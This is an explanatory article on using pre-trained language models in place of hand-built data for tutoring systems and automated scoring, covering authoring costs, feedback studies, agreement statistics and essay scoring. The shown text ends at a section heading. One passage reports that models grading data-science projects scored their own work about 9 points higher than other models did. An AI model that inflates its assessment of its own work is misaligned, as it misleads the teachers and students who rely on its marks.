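# Generative AI in place of hand-built training data in tutoring and assessment software: what changes for developers

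## What developers built by hand, and what pre-trained models offered instead

An intelligent tutoring system follows a student's work step by step and responds with feedback, hints and suitable problems. An automated scorer marks answers that students write in their own words. Both kinds of software go back more than fifty years, and for most of that time every new course or exam question needed its own hand-built material. Someone had to write the hints, or mark several hundred sample essays, before the software could help students. Around 2020 developers began replacing part of that work with foundation models, which a laboratory trains once on very broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. In education these are nearly always large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece.

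How much work this saves depends on the kind of data. A hint, a marked essay and a record of how 500 children answered a question serve different purposes, and a language model is a much better substitute for some of them than for others.

### Inside a tutoring system

Descriptions of tutoring systems usually name four parts. The domain model holds the steps and rules of a correct solution, and often the common mistakes. The student model is a running estimate of what one learner has mastered. The tutoring model determines when to offer help and what kind. The interface is the screen the student works on, which normally breaks a problem into visible steps. Researchers also distinguish the "inner loop", the guidance within a single problem, from the "outer loop", the choice of the next problem.

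The domain model used to take most of the skill needed to build a tutor. In Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics programs from Carnegie Mellon University that more than 2,600 US schools were using by 2009, this model is a set of if-then rules that together can solve a problem the way a competent student would. Writing those rules takes a programmer with AI training. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) described an alternative called example tracing. The person building the tutor solves the problem on the screen students will use, a recorder stores each step in a diagram called a behavior graph, and the finished tutor compares students' steps with the diagram.

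For a problem such as 1/4 + 1/6, the author demonstrates the solution in twelfths, then records a second path in twenty-fourths, because otherwise the tutor would mark a correct answer wrong. She adds the wrong answer 2/10 with a message for students who add the numerators and denominators separately. Each step gets hints and a skill label ("find a common denominator"), which the software uses to update its estimate of what the student knows (knowledge tracing). In the follow-up *Example-tracing Tutors*, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues put a study of how students think about the topic before this work and pilot testing with students after it. Once a graph works, the author can swap its numbers for variables and fill in new problems from a spreadsheet, so the second problem of a type takes far less work than the first.

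Tutors that hold a conversation, AutoTutor being the best known, needed scripted dialogue as well.

### What the authoring cost

The usual estimate is 200 to 300 hours of development for each hour of instruction. Aleven and colleagues trace the lower figure to Woolf and Cunningham (1987) and the upper one to Murray (2003), and they estimate that the algebra and geometry Cognitive Tutors took roughly 200 hours per hour of instruction. *The Assistment Builder* (Razzaq, Parvarczki and colleagues, 2008) also starts from the 200-hour figure. By the usual estimate, a ten-hour course takes 2,000 to 3,000 hours, or about a year to a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

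These figures are imprecise, though nobody seems to think the true figure was small. Murray called 300 hours a very rough estimate, commonly used for conventional computer-based lessons, and many developers reconstructed their hours from memory.

Authoring tools cut development time considerably. Four projects that used the Carnegie Mellon tools to make more than an hour of instruction reported 107, 87, 85 and 48 hours of development per hour of instruction. At those rates, the ten-hour course would take between 480 and 1,070 hours. Projects that made an hour or less did no better than the old estimates, probably because they ended before the time saved could make up for the start-up effort. Aleven and colleagues also estimate a four- to eightfold saving in cost. This combines a three- to fourfold reduction in time with the assumption that programmers with AI doctorates cost one and a half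 to two times as much as the non-programmers who could now do the job. These figures exclude work on the tools themselves, which had taken the team about 60 person-years by the time of the follow-up paper.

Building tutors with the ASSISTments Builder, a tool for simpler tutors, took 28 to 40 hours per hour of instruction. This range is not directly comparable with Carnegie Mellon's 48 to 107 hours, because the ASSISTments study timed only the work that authors did inside the tool, while the Carnegie Mellon figures run from first conception to debugging. There may be no such figure for conversational tutors. *Ruffle&Riley* (2023), which describes an early attempt to generate such tutors from existing teaching materials with a language model, found no published ratio for AutoTutor-style authoring.

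At Georgia Tech, an AI coach called Ivy answers questions in an online graduate course. It relies on a structured description of each skill's goal, its steps, and the conditions under which each step applies. Experts needed six to seven hours to write one description. In *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach*, Dass, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave lecture transcripts and a strict template to Google's Gemini 3 and had experts correct the drafts. Correction took an average of 1.9 hours per skill for the five skills they timed. At that rate, all 23 skills in the course would take about 44 hours instead of about 150.

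Every draft fitted the template, but only 45% of the tasks in the raw drafts had any method for carrying them out, against 95% after the experts had finished. The experts also split up steps that Gemini had lumped together and tightened conditions that failed on unusual cases. The time saving was about two thirds, against a baseline taken from developers' own logs. The Carnegie Mellon tools had achieved roughly the same proportional saving in 2009 without a language model, but this one came on top of a method that was already fairly quick, and it made full coverage of the course practical for the first time. The team is still measuring whether students learn more from the result.

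### Marked answers, test questions and response records

An automated scorer has fewer parts. Test-makers write a rubric that sets the criteria for each mark, and human raters use it to mark a sample of real answers. A statistical model then relates features of the text to the raters' marks. In older systems, people also chose the features, such as sentence length, vocabulary or grammatical accuracy. The marked answers are the labelled data. Developers keep some of them out of training as an evaluation set, which they use to test the scorer.

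The trouble is that the marks seldom carried over from one question to the next. Most of the scoring models at ACT, the American testing organisation, were specific to a single essay question, according to ACT's *CRASE Essay Scoring Model Performance* (2023). For a single question, *Sample-Size Requirements for Automated Essay Scoring* (2008), from the testing company ETS, found several hundred essays sufficient where the purpose was feedback to the writer. Where one model covered a family of similar questions, fewer than 100 essays for each were often enough. Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor needed around 500 per question for high-stakes tests. So a new question meant a new round of marking. (Testing people call the essay question a "prompt", which is confusing now that the same word means the instructions a developer gives to a language model.)

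Questions themselves are expensive to develop, and writing them is the smaller part of the cost. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) gives figures for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of school achievement. Writing and reviewing one question cost about $3,700 on average, and trying it out on students cost about $36,500. Roughly half of new questions fail when tried out, so each usable question costs about $80,000 to develop. NAEP is unusually expensive. The panel thought that writing, review and piloting together typically cost from a few hundred dollars to under $3,000 elsewhere, and it warned that NAEP's piloting figure probably includes fixed costs. If the proportions elsewhere are similar to NAEP's, a model that drafts questions for almost nothing removes only a small part of the total cost.

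The pilot produces records of which students answered which questions and whether they got them right. Test-makers use these records to estimate how hard each question is, a step called calibration. Calibration requires a large sample that resembles the students who will eventually take the test.

### Pre-training and the ways to adapt a model

Pre-training needs no marked answers, because the next word in the text serves as the answer. The developer takes a huge amount of ordinary text and has the model predict each word from the words before it by giving a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to make the actual next word more probable. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next word. Google's BERT, from 2018, used a variant in which the model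 fills in missing words in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could take on a new task from a plain-language description, though OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do so.

A developer who wants such a model to mark a biology question on photosynthesis, for example, has several options. In zero-shot use, the developer puts the rubric and the student's answer into the prompt and asks for a mark. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of answers that teachers have already marked. Fine-tuning trains the model further on marked answers, which changes its parameters. This again requires some hand-labelling, though usually less than before. With retrieval, software searches documents such as the school's textbook or marking guide and copies the relevant passages into the prompt. The school can then update the system by replacing a document, without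 retraining the model.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports that commercial models from OpenAI and Google can now score answers with little or no fine-tuning. The results still vary with the model, its settings, the wording of the prompt, the design of the rubric and the number of score levels, and models that reason at length before answering can read too much into what a student wrote. Developers must choose among these options and check their choice against human marks, so they still need an evaluation set even when they no longer need a training set. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 tutoring studies, cites work in which training a model on dialogues between students and tutors made it worse at facts and reasoning.

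### Why plain text can stand in for labels, and where it runs out

The statistical model in the old photosynthesis scorer had to learn from several hundred marked answers alone both that "plants take in carbon dioxide" and "CO2 goes into the leaves" make the same point, and where this particular examiner draws the line between two marks and three. Ordinary text is full of evidence about which phrasings mean the same thing. A model that predicts such text well has had to capture a great deal about which phrasings are equivalent and which explanations are coherent, so a developer needs labels, if any, only to teach it where the examiner draws the line.

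Pre-training can also help a model recognise students' mistakes. For example, a child who answers 315 to 26 + 19 has added each column correctly (2 + 1 and 6 + 9) and written the results side by side. Teachers discuss errors like this in print and online, so a general model can draw on that material even if nobody labels examples for the task. ProtoTransformer, a 2021 Stanford system for giving feedback on student code, was an early attempt to build on pre-training in this way, using a few labelled examples per question.

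A school's own marking standard exists in its rubrics, in past scripts and partly in the heads of its staff, so pre-training cannot have included it unless some of that is public. The same is true of a particular student's recent mistakes. Software can include both in a prompt if somebody has recorded them, but many developers skip this step. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 20 had an explicit model of what the learner knew, and in 14 of those the estimate affected what the tutor did next. Developers can now build a conversational tutor with a single prompt, but by default it has no student model.

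A new question has no response records until students answer it, so some researchers have tried simulated students, which are models instructed to answer as a learner would. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with 536 real middle-school students on a 15-question fractions test. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.0 Flash, in its reasoning mode, only to predict a typical student's answers, the simulated ranking of questions by difficulty barely matched the real one (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 is perfect). Simulated students tend to be too good and too alike. When the researchers told the model which of five fraction skills each imaginary student had mastered, the correlation rose to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills copied that of the real group. The method is probably useful for early drafts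 of a test, but the realistic mix came from the real students' answers, which the method is meant to avoid collecting.

Without such help, the errors can be bad enough to change decisions. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), the lowest of four response categories made up 21.5% of people's responses to a set of items about personal computers, but only 0.18% of the model-generated responses. A developer with only the generated data would have merged the two lowest categories and written harder items. The human data supported keeping both categories and writing easier items as well.

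### The 2021 claim and the reply to it

Researchers made the case for switching to pre-trained models before most of these systems existed. In the education section of a long 2021 Stanford report on foundation models, Ali Malik and co-authors objected that earlier work had produced custom solutions to very specific tasks, each needing its own large dataset collected from scratch. Because such datasets were difficult and costly to make, they called this approach "fundamentally limited" and asked whether general-purpose methods could serve many tasks and subjects at once. They thought GPT-3 could already help with subject matter, but that working out why a student had made a mistake was much less explored, and that the best data for it, teachers' written feedback, was mostly in private collections.

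This claim seems right about coverage, and the authoring ratios support it, but hand-built tutors could still teach well. Aleven and colleagues cite an independent trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra with 17,000 students in 150 schools, in which a year with the program nearly doubled learning compared with ordinary teaching. Developers built good tutors by hand for a few subjects, but covering the rest would have taken too much work.

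Blodgett and Madaio (2021), at Microsoft Research, responded the same year in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*. Their main worry was that these models would make teaching uniform. Whoever picks the training data also picks a style of teaching, usually without meaning to, and spreads it to every product built on the model. Malik and co-authors had suggested lecture videos as one source of training data, but Blodgett and Madaio pointed to research that finds lectures less effective than active learning. Another suggested source was Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, where the feedback is often poor teaching and the culture drives away beginners and women.

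They also noted that a filter applied to one widely used collection of web text disproportionately removed documents in African American English. A model trained on such text may treat the dominant variety of English as the correct one, and students who speak another variety would then have to adapt to get good feedback on their writing.

Blodgett and Madaio also objected that teachers and students get a say in a pre-trained model only once it exists, because the big choices about data, tasks and evaluation come early and cost a great deal of money. Communities, by contrast, argue in public over what schools teach and how. Some of what good teachers use, such as knowing what is going on in a child's life, never enters a dataset, and they feared that developers would respond by collecting more data on children.

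These points are not equally well supported. The finding about the filter is direct evidence about training text, but it does not show how a given scorer treats a given student, so developers have to test each system. The argument about teaching style rests largely on earlier technologies such as online lecture courses. Blodgett and Madaio's prediction that the promised benefits were unlikely now looks too pessimistic. Adak and colleagues found human studies in which language-model tutors improved learning, depending on how the tutoring was structured and how engaged the students were, though only 34 of their 88 studies measured any such outcome. The objection about control is harder to dismiss. Teachers can now write the prompt and choose the documents for retrieval, which is more influence than Blodgett and Madaio allowed for, but they still have no say in what went into the model.

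Neither side's argument can be settled for education as a whole, because marking an essay, holding a conversation and estimating what a child knows require such different material. Each system has to be examined separately, using the same four questions. What did people build by hand before? What did the model replace? What did people still have to supply, including the work of checking drafts and marking an evaluation set? What new dependence or failure appeared once the model was in place?

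## Labelling student code and tutors' remarks from a few examples

Programming teachers have long used unit tests to mark work automatically without labelled data. The tests run a student's program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. A failed test shows that the program is wrong, but seldom shows what the mistake is. Someone has to read the code and work out what the student misunderstood, which is at least as hard as debugging another person's program. *ProtoTransformer* (Wu, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study in which university teaching assistants took 25 hours to label 800 short programs in Blockly, a beginners' language made of blocks, or just under two minutes per program. A new exercise would need its own labels.

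Developers cannot avoid the work of labelling by covering only the common answers. In a large class, a few programs recur often, but most are unique, and struggling students write many of the unusual ones.

### Ten examples of each mistake

With ProtoTransformer, Wu and colleagues tried to reuse old marking. Their data came from eight exams in an introductory Python course, collected over three years, and included 63 questions and about 24,800 student solutions. At least one teaching assistant had filled in a rubric for each solution. The researchers split the rubrics into yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a program's loop stops too early. After dropping mistakes with too few examples, they had 259 tasks and held back 20 for testing.

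The system itself is a network that converts a program, together with the text of the question and the rubric item, into a list of several hundred numbers (an embedding). Training on one old task after another moves programs with the same mistake closer together and other programs further away. For a new question, an instructor labels ten programs that show a given mistake and ten that do not. The system then averages the embeddings in each group to get the group's prototype:

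*p*(c) = [*f*(x₁) + *f*(x₂) + … + *f*(x_K)] / K

Here *f*(x) is the embedding of program x, and K is the number of labelled programs in group c. A new program gets the label of the nearest prototype.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and each group has three programs. The programs with the loop mistake are at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3), so their prototype is (2, 4). The programs without it are at (6, 1), (7, 2) and (8, 3), so their prototype is (7, 2). A new program at (3, 3) is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, from the first prototype and √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12, from the second, so the system reports the loop mistake. The system can also turn the distances into a probability for the loop mistake, e^−1.41 / (e^−1.41 + e^−4.12), which is about 0.94 (leaving out a scaling factor). Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct group.

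A few hundred tasks are not many for training such a network from scratch, so Wu and colleagues started from CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on unlabelled code in six programming languages. They also made practice tasks that needed no marking, such as filling in a hidden keyword or predicting which error message Python would give. Either kind improved results by six or seven points.

The table gives average precision, which measures how reliably a system ranks programs with a mistake above programs without it. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

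| New to the system at test time | ProtoTransformer | Ordinary supervised training | Teaching assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some rubric items | 84.2% | 66.9% | 82.5% |
| Whole questions | 88.1% | 64.5% | 82.5% |
| A whole exam | 74.2% | 65.8% | 82.5% |

Wu and colleagues lead with the middle row, where their system scored 88%, against 82% for teaching assistants and 65% for a classifier trained separately on each task. This is a good result, but the comparison with the assistants is only rough, because their 82% is the rate at which they agreed with one another when they marked the same solutions. The bottom row is closer to what instructors face when they set next year's exam, and there the system scored below the assistants.

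Wu and colleagues found that pre-trained weights improved results on student code by a little over 10 points, which is still a large gain. A model pre-trained on English text instead of code gave about half that improvement. Their largest reported gain, 30 points, came from a side experiment on sorting newsgroup posts by topic. Without pre-trained weights, the ordinary classifier did no better than chance.

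The researchers then used the system on 16,000 student solutions to a diagnostic exam in a large online course, where students had previously had to assess themselves. The 1,096 students who answered a survey agreed with 97.9% of the roughly 15,000 pieces of feedback they received, and rated its usefulness at 4.6 out of 5. Beginners may struggle to spot a wrong diagnosis, so their answers are better evidence that they welcomed the feedback than that it was correct. The feedback had no effect on grades.

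ProtoTransformer reduced the labelling for each new question, but it depended on three years of marked exams and on a rubric for every question. Finding ten examples can also take a long time. If one student in 50 makes a certain mistake, an instructor has to read about 500 programs to collect ten cases, which would take around 16 hours at the Blockly rate.

### Feedback from a prompt

With a prompted model, a developer can skip the archive, the practice tasks and the ten examples. Agni, a web platform for learning to program, sends a language model the exercise, the expected solution and the student's code, with instructions to write a hint of at most two sentences about a single bug, without code or the answer. Its developers describe the platform in *Exploiting Generative AI to Scale up Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Ferreira and Leal, 2026). Nobody labels any student work, though teachers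 still supply the solution and correct the lists of concepts that the model extracts from their lessons. In a very small evaluation, six people with computing backgrounds rated two hints, and each hint averaged 4.83 out of 5.

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) reports a larger test, run in autumn 2025 in an introductory Python course at an American university. It covers 6,693 submissions from 215 students. The instructors' unit tests determined whether each program passed. When one failed, the student got a short hint from GPT-4o-mini, a new test case that the same model generated to expose the bug, or only the result. GPT-4.1 rated 92.5% of a sample of 442 hints as helpful, 5.4% as vague and 2.0% as incorrect.

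The generated test cases were much worse than the hints. Only 66% were valid, meaning the student's program failed them and the reference solution passed. The reference solution also failed another 24%, so the expected answers in those tests were wrong, and the remaining 10% exposed no problem. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers checked each kind of feedback. They could check test cases by running them, but they used one OpenAI model to grade another's hints, so the 2% figure for hints may be too low. A developer who has a reference solution can run every generated test against it and discard the ones it fails.

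The odds of eventually solving the problem were about 2.3 times as high for students who received hints as for students who saw only the verdict. Test cases made no clear difference. Heickal and Lan treat these results as associations because feedback appeared only after a failed attempt.

In a second course, on web development, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, 2026) gave some students feedback from GPT-4o. Depending on the format of the feedback, those students reached a correct solution in roughly 11% to 19% less time than students who saw only the usual error messages. About the same share of each group eventually solved the exercise.

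The messages that students marked as poor are more instructive, though there were only 31 such votes, too few for an error rate. The researchers read all of them. In 12 cases GPT-4o recommended a fix for an older version of the technology, in 12 it objected to code that followed the course's own examples, and in seven it found nothing wrong with a program that was failing its tests. (A message could have more than one fault.) In those seven cases the software had the failed test results, but the prompt did not include them. Outdated advice is harder to fix. Most of the complaints came from the part of the course that taught technologies released after GPT-4o's training data ended. Handwritten hints also go out of date, but a teacher who changes the course knows which ones to rewrite.

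Unit tests can help a model write feedback as well as determine whether a program is correct. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) includes the test cases in the prompt and has the model repair the student's program with as few changes as possible, so that it passes all of them, and write feedback on each line where it found a mistake. A second model then checks the feedback. Software can run the repaired program before the student sees anything, which catches many wrong diagnoses but doesn't check whether the explanation is clear or gives too much away.

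### Work that unit tests cannot mark

Students in data-science courses often submit notebooks, which mix code, charts and written analysis. A student might remove one variable from a model, retrain it and explain what changed. The right explanation depends on which variable the student removed, so no fixed test can mark it.

In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) describe a grader they built for such work and used in a machine-learning course in spring 2026. A model drafts a rubric from the instructor's solution, then loosens any criterion that would penalise a valid alternative. Linked questions go into a single prompt so the model can judge the explanation against the student's own earlier choice. Instructors write the solution, check the rubric and review every score before release. A single run of GPT-4.1 over 23 students' homework cost about $2.41. The instructors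 estimated that marking it by hand would take ten hours, but nobody measured how long they spent reviewing the model's scores.

On nine older assignments, GPT-4.1's totals differed from the staff's by an average of 4% to 20% of the available marks. When the researchers graded the same homework five times, GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of students the same total each time, but the newer, stronger GPT-5 did so for only 13.0%. The researchers attribute most of this difference to randomness in the models' output, which developers can turn off almost entirely in GPT-4.1 but not in the GPT-5 models tested.

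The output of newer models still needs checking. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, an assignment written for third-year statistics students, then had the same models mark the results. When a model marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. Models also tended to score their own projects about 9 points higher than the other models did. The graders had a rubric and a report on whether the code ran, but no reference solution, because each project had its own question and data. The rubric gives a project zero for certain breaches, such as using simulated data in place of real data, so a project can get zero because a model wrongly detected a breach.

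### Counting agreement on what a tutor is doing

Tutoring transcripts present the same labelling problem, but there are no unit tests to help. Researchers label each of a tutor's remarks as a question, a hint, a correction and so on to learn which kinds of tutoring work, and developers can use the same labels to train and test software. One earlier classifier of classroom talk was trained on 15,000 labelled turns.

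There is usually no way to check such a label except against another person's, so results come as agreement rates. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is common. Suppose a person and a model each sort 100 remarks into hints and everything else:

| | Model: hint | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: hint | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Person: other | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

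They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 remarks. But some of that agreement would happen even if each had handed out the same number of labels at random. By chance, both would choose "hint" 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the time and "other" 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the time, or 62% altogether. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two actually achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

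A useless model that labelled every remark "other" would also agree with the person 80% of the time. Chance agreement would then be 80% as well, and kappa would be zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a common rule of thumb describes 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. (For ordered scores such as essay marks, testing companies use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more.)

The same table gives two other common measures, precision and recall. Of the 30 remarks the model labelled as hints, 15 were hints, so its precision is 0.50. It found 15 of the 20 real hints, so its recall is 0.75. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.60.

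In 2023 experiments reported in *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI*, He and Xu (2025) tested prompted models on the CIMA corpus, short Italian lessons in which paid volunteers played tutor and student. When the prompt gave GPT-3.5 only the names of four labels (question, hint, correction and confirmation), its F1 score averaged 0.46. Adding a one-line definition of each label raised the average to 0.69. The score for hints rose most, from 0.10 to 0.51, probably because the definition covered any additional information from the tutor, which is broader than the everyday meaning of "hint". Instructions to work step by step made almost no difference on their own, but adding the student's previous remark helped.

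GPT-4 reached a kappa of 0.74 with the best prompt. This score is probably too high, since He and Xu used only 80 remarks, 20 of each type, and picked the most promising prompts on the same 80 remarks used for the final score. Their method needed no labels for training, but without the 80 labels they could not have known that the definitions mattered so much.

Remarks from real classrooms are harder to label. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, tested six leading models on more than 10,000 teacher remarks from school mathematics lessons. Trained coders had sorted the remarks into types such as restating a student's words, rephrasing an idea in academic language, or pressing for reasoning, and had agreed with one another at a kappa above 0.90. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 0.48 from definitions alone and 0.58 when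 the prompt also included every example from the human coders' manual. Adding the examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.38 to 0.57 but hardly changed GPT-5's.

Even at its best, Claude 4.5 Opus had a precision of 0.56, so nearly half of its labels were false positives. Its accuracy varied widely between types of remark. It labelled restating fairly well (a kappa of 0.71), perhaps because a repeated phrase is visible in the text. It found 98% of the remarks that pressed for reasoning, but only 24% of those it flagged were real cases. If a dashboard built on these labels showed that a teacher had pressed for reasoning 40 times, about ten of those would be real. The same labels could still save a researcher a lot of time, because she would only need to read the flagged remarks and would miss very few real cases. All six models now have successors, so these scores are a baseline from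 late 2025, and a developer would have to repeat the test to know how much the newer models have improved.

### Small models trained on a large model's labels

Sending every remark or essay to a large model can be slow and expensive, and licences sometimes forbid it. Some developers therefore use the large model only once, to label a training set, and then train a small classifier on those labels, a method called distillation.

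Pearson is using a large model to label training data for Navvy, a tool that highlights mistakes in schoolchildren's writing. Its developers had no human labels for run-on sentences, fragments and comma errors, so the large model labelled 4,880 essays from grades 3 to 8. They then fine-tuned ModernBERT, a much smaller model, on those labels. A person reviewed a sample of the large model's labels. The developers also had to hand-label a small set of essays from four grades, because the original labels did not show which errors a teacher would point out at each age. They are due to present the work on 9 December 2026, according to an announcement by the National Council on Measurement in Education, an American professional body, titled *Distilling LLM Error Judgments into Small, Calibrated Models for K–12 Writing Feedback*.

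Generated text can serve as training material in the same way. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a small tutoring model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that was trained on remarks generated by GPT-4o.

The small model inherits the large one's mistakes, and consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can partly ignore occasional random errors because they follow no pattern, but it learns consistent ones. For example, a small model trained on Claude 4.5 Opus's labels for "pressing for reasoning" would learn to apply that label to far too many remarks.

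Developers can measure the small model's accuracy only by checking it against labels from people, because comparing it with the large model gives only a range. Suppose the large model is right on 90% of remarks, and the small one matches it on 95%. The small model's accuracy could then be anywhere from 85%, if every mismatch falls where the large model was right, to 95%, if every mismatch corrects one of the large model's errors.

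### Rethinking the right answer

All of these tests treat human labels as the truth. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, argue that researchers in educational AI do this too casually. One experienced teacher may see a hint as good support while another thinks it gives away the answer, and both can have sound reasons. When a team discusses such cases until kappa passes 0.8, the score looks reassuring, but the data no longer show the disagreement. Raters can also agree on something wrong. If a manual defines engagement as raising a hand, raters will apply that definition consistently, and software trained on their labels will miss students who pay attention without raising a hand.

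Thomas and colleagues want researchers to respond to a low kappa by examining where the raters disagree, and to report who the raters were and how they settled their differences. Labels can include a confidence rating, or more than one value where several readings are defensible. This approach seems right for difficult judgements about teaching, but a careless team could excuse poor labels as honest disagreement, and readers cannot distinguish the two from kappa alone. The detailed reporting they ask for would help, because outsiders could then check the disputed cases.

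Thomas and colleagues are more worried about models as annotators. People who see a model's label first may just accept it, and they cite a study in which such suggestions made human labelling less accurate when the model was wrong. A reviewer can avoid this by labelling the sample before seeing the model's answers. Thomas and colleagues also warn against circular validation, in which one model checks another and both miss the same errors. The GPT-4.1 ratings of GPT-4o-mini's hints are open to this objection, as is the part of Pearson's evaluation that adds essays labelled by a model to the small set labelled by hand.

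According to Thomas and colleagues, the strongest evidence would be that a system trained on the labels improves students' learning, but few developers can run a trial every time they change a prompt. For ordinary decisions, they point to an easier test in which at least three people label 50 to 100 examples. The model is an acceptable substitute if it matches the group as well as an individual member does. At the rate for labelling Blockly programs, three people would need a little over nine hours in total to label 100 student programs each.

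## Scoring essays without scored examples, and the Texas state test

The first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, dates from 1966. It predicted a score from things a computer could count, such as words, sentence lengths and punctuation marks. Later engines added many more of these features, but the principle stayed the same. A very simple engine might use this formula (the figures are invented):

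predicted score = 1.2 + 0.006 × words − 0.05 × errors

An essay of 300 words with eight errors would get 1.2 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 2.6, which rounds to 3. In training, the software adjusts the numbers in the formula to bring its predictions as close as possible to the human scores, usually by minimizing the squared differences.

Such a formula rarely works for a new question. The new question may invite shorter answers, or ask for evidence from a passage instead of an opinion, and then a length of 300 words no longer predicts the same score.

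A zero-shot model gets only the question, the rubric, the score range and the essay, so it has not seen how a particular team of raters applies the rubric. Two raters may disagree about whether the same essay shows "adequate development" or "limited development", and teams normally settle such differences by discussing sample essays. Without those discussions, a model could rank every essay correctly and still score all of them too high.

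### Measuring agreement on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 5 that should have been a 4 counts as much as a 5 that should have been a 1. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard measure for essay scores, squares the gap between the two scores. A two-point miss therefore counts four times as much as a one-point miss:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores for each essay) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

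The chance figure is the average squared gap when every human score is paired with every model score, regardless of which essay they belong to. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a model ranks five essays correctly but scores each one a point too high. The table shows this for two sets of human scores, one spread out and one bunched in the middle.

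| Human scores | Model scores | Actual squared gap | Chance squared gap | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.44 |

The model misses every score by one point in both rows. Its QWK looks good in the first row, because one point is small compared with the differences between the essays' scores, but mediocre in the second. QWK figures from different sets of essays are therefore hard to compare, and a model with a high QWK can still make a constant error.

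For this reason testing companies look at more than one measure. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the contractors who score STAAR, the Texas state test, want a QWK of at least 0.70 on essays and an average engine score within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The model in the first row would meet the QWK criterion but miss the one for average score, since its average is 0.71 standard deviations too high.

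### How closely prompted models match human raters

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that had appeared by August 2025. Most of the agreement figures, which include correlations as well as QWK, fell between 0.30 and 0.80, but QWK values ranged from −0.10 to 0.97. The researchers did not calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result while others reported dozens. GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, so the results mostly come from models that are now several generations old. Only three studies covered primary-school children.

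A range of 0.30 to 0.80 runs from a useless scorer to one that many testing programmes would accept. Differences in the essays, rubric, prompt and model all contribute to this range, and separating their effects requires holding some of them constant.

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same essays: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Meta's Llama. Two sets of essays came from ASAP, a collection of American school essays used as a benchmark since 2012, and a third came from DREsS, a collection of essays by university students learning English. On the ASAP essays, the two human raters agreed at a QWK of 0.72, while every model's agreement with the human raters was below 0.30. On DREsS, the best model reached 0.34.

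The models ranked essays better than these figures suggest. On one ASAP set, Llama 3's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.57, and correlation ignores any constant difference between two raters. Part of the trouble was that the models avoided the ends of the scale, tending to score weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower.

When the researchers read essays on which the models and human raters disagreed widely, they found that the models had been generous to short, thin essays that at least addressed the question. The models had also marked down long, well-argued essays for spelling and punctuation mistakes that the human raters had let pass. The human raters may not have been right every time. In Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, human scores on a newer ASAP collection correlated with essay length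 at 0.71, compared with 0.47 for scores from Llama 3.1 70B. The data cannot show whether the human raters rewarded length for its own sake or longer essays developed their ideas better and the model missed some of that.

Mathew and colleagues also found that the models' written comments matched their scores, with more praise for essays that scored well. The comments can help a teacher see why a model gave an essay a 3, but that score may still be wrong.

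Newer models did not consistently agree more closely with human scorers. GPT-4.1 had the smallest errors of the GPT models on DREsS, and GPT-5 mini had the smallest on ASAP. GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025, so the best current models may well do better.

### Training on scored essays still helps

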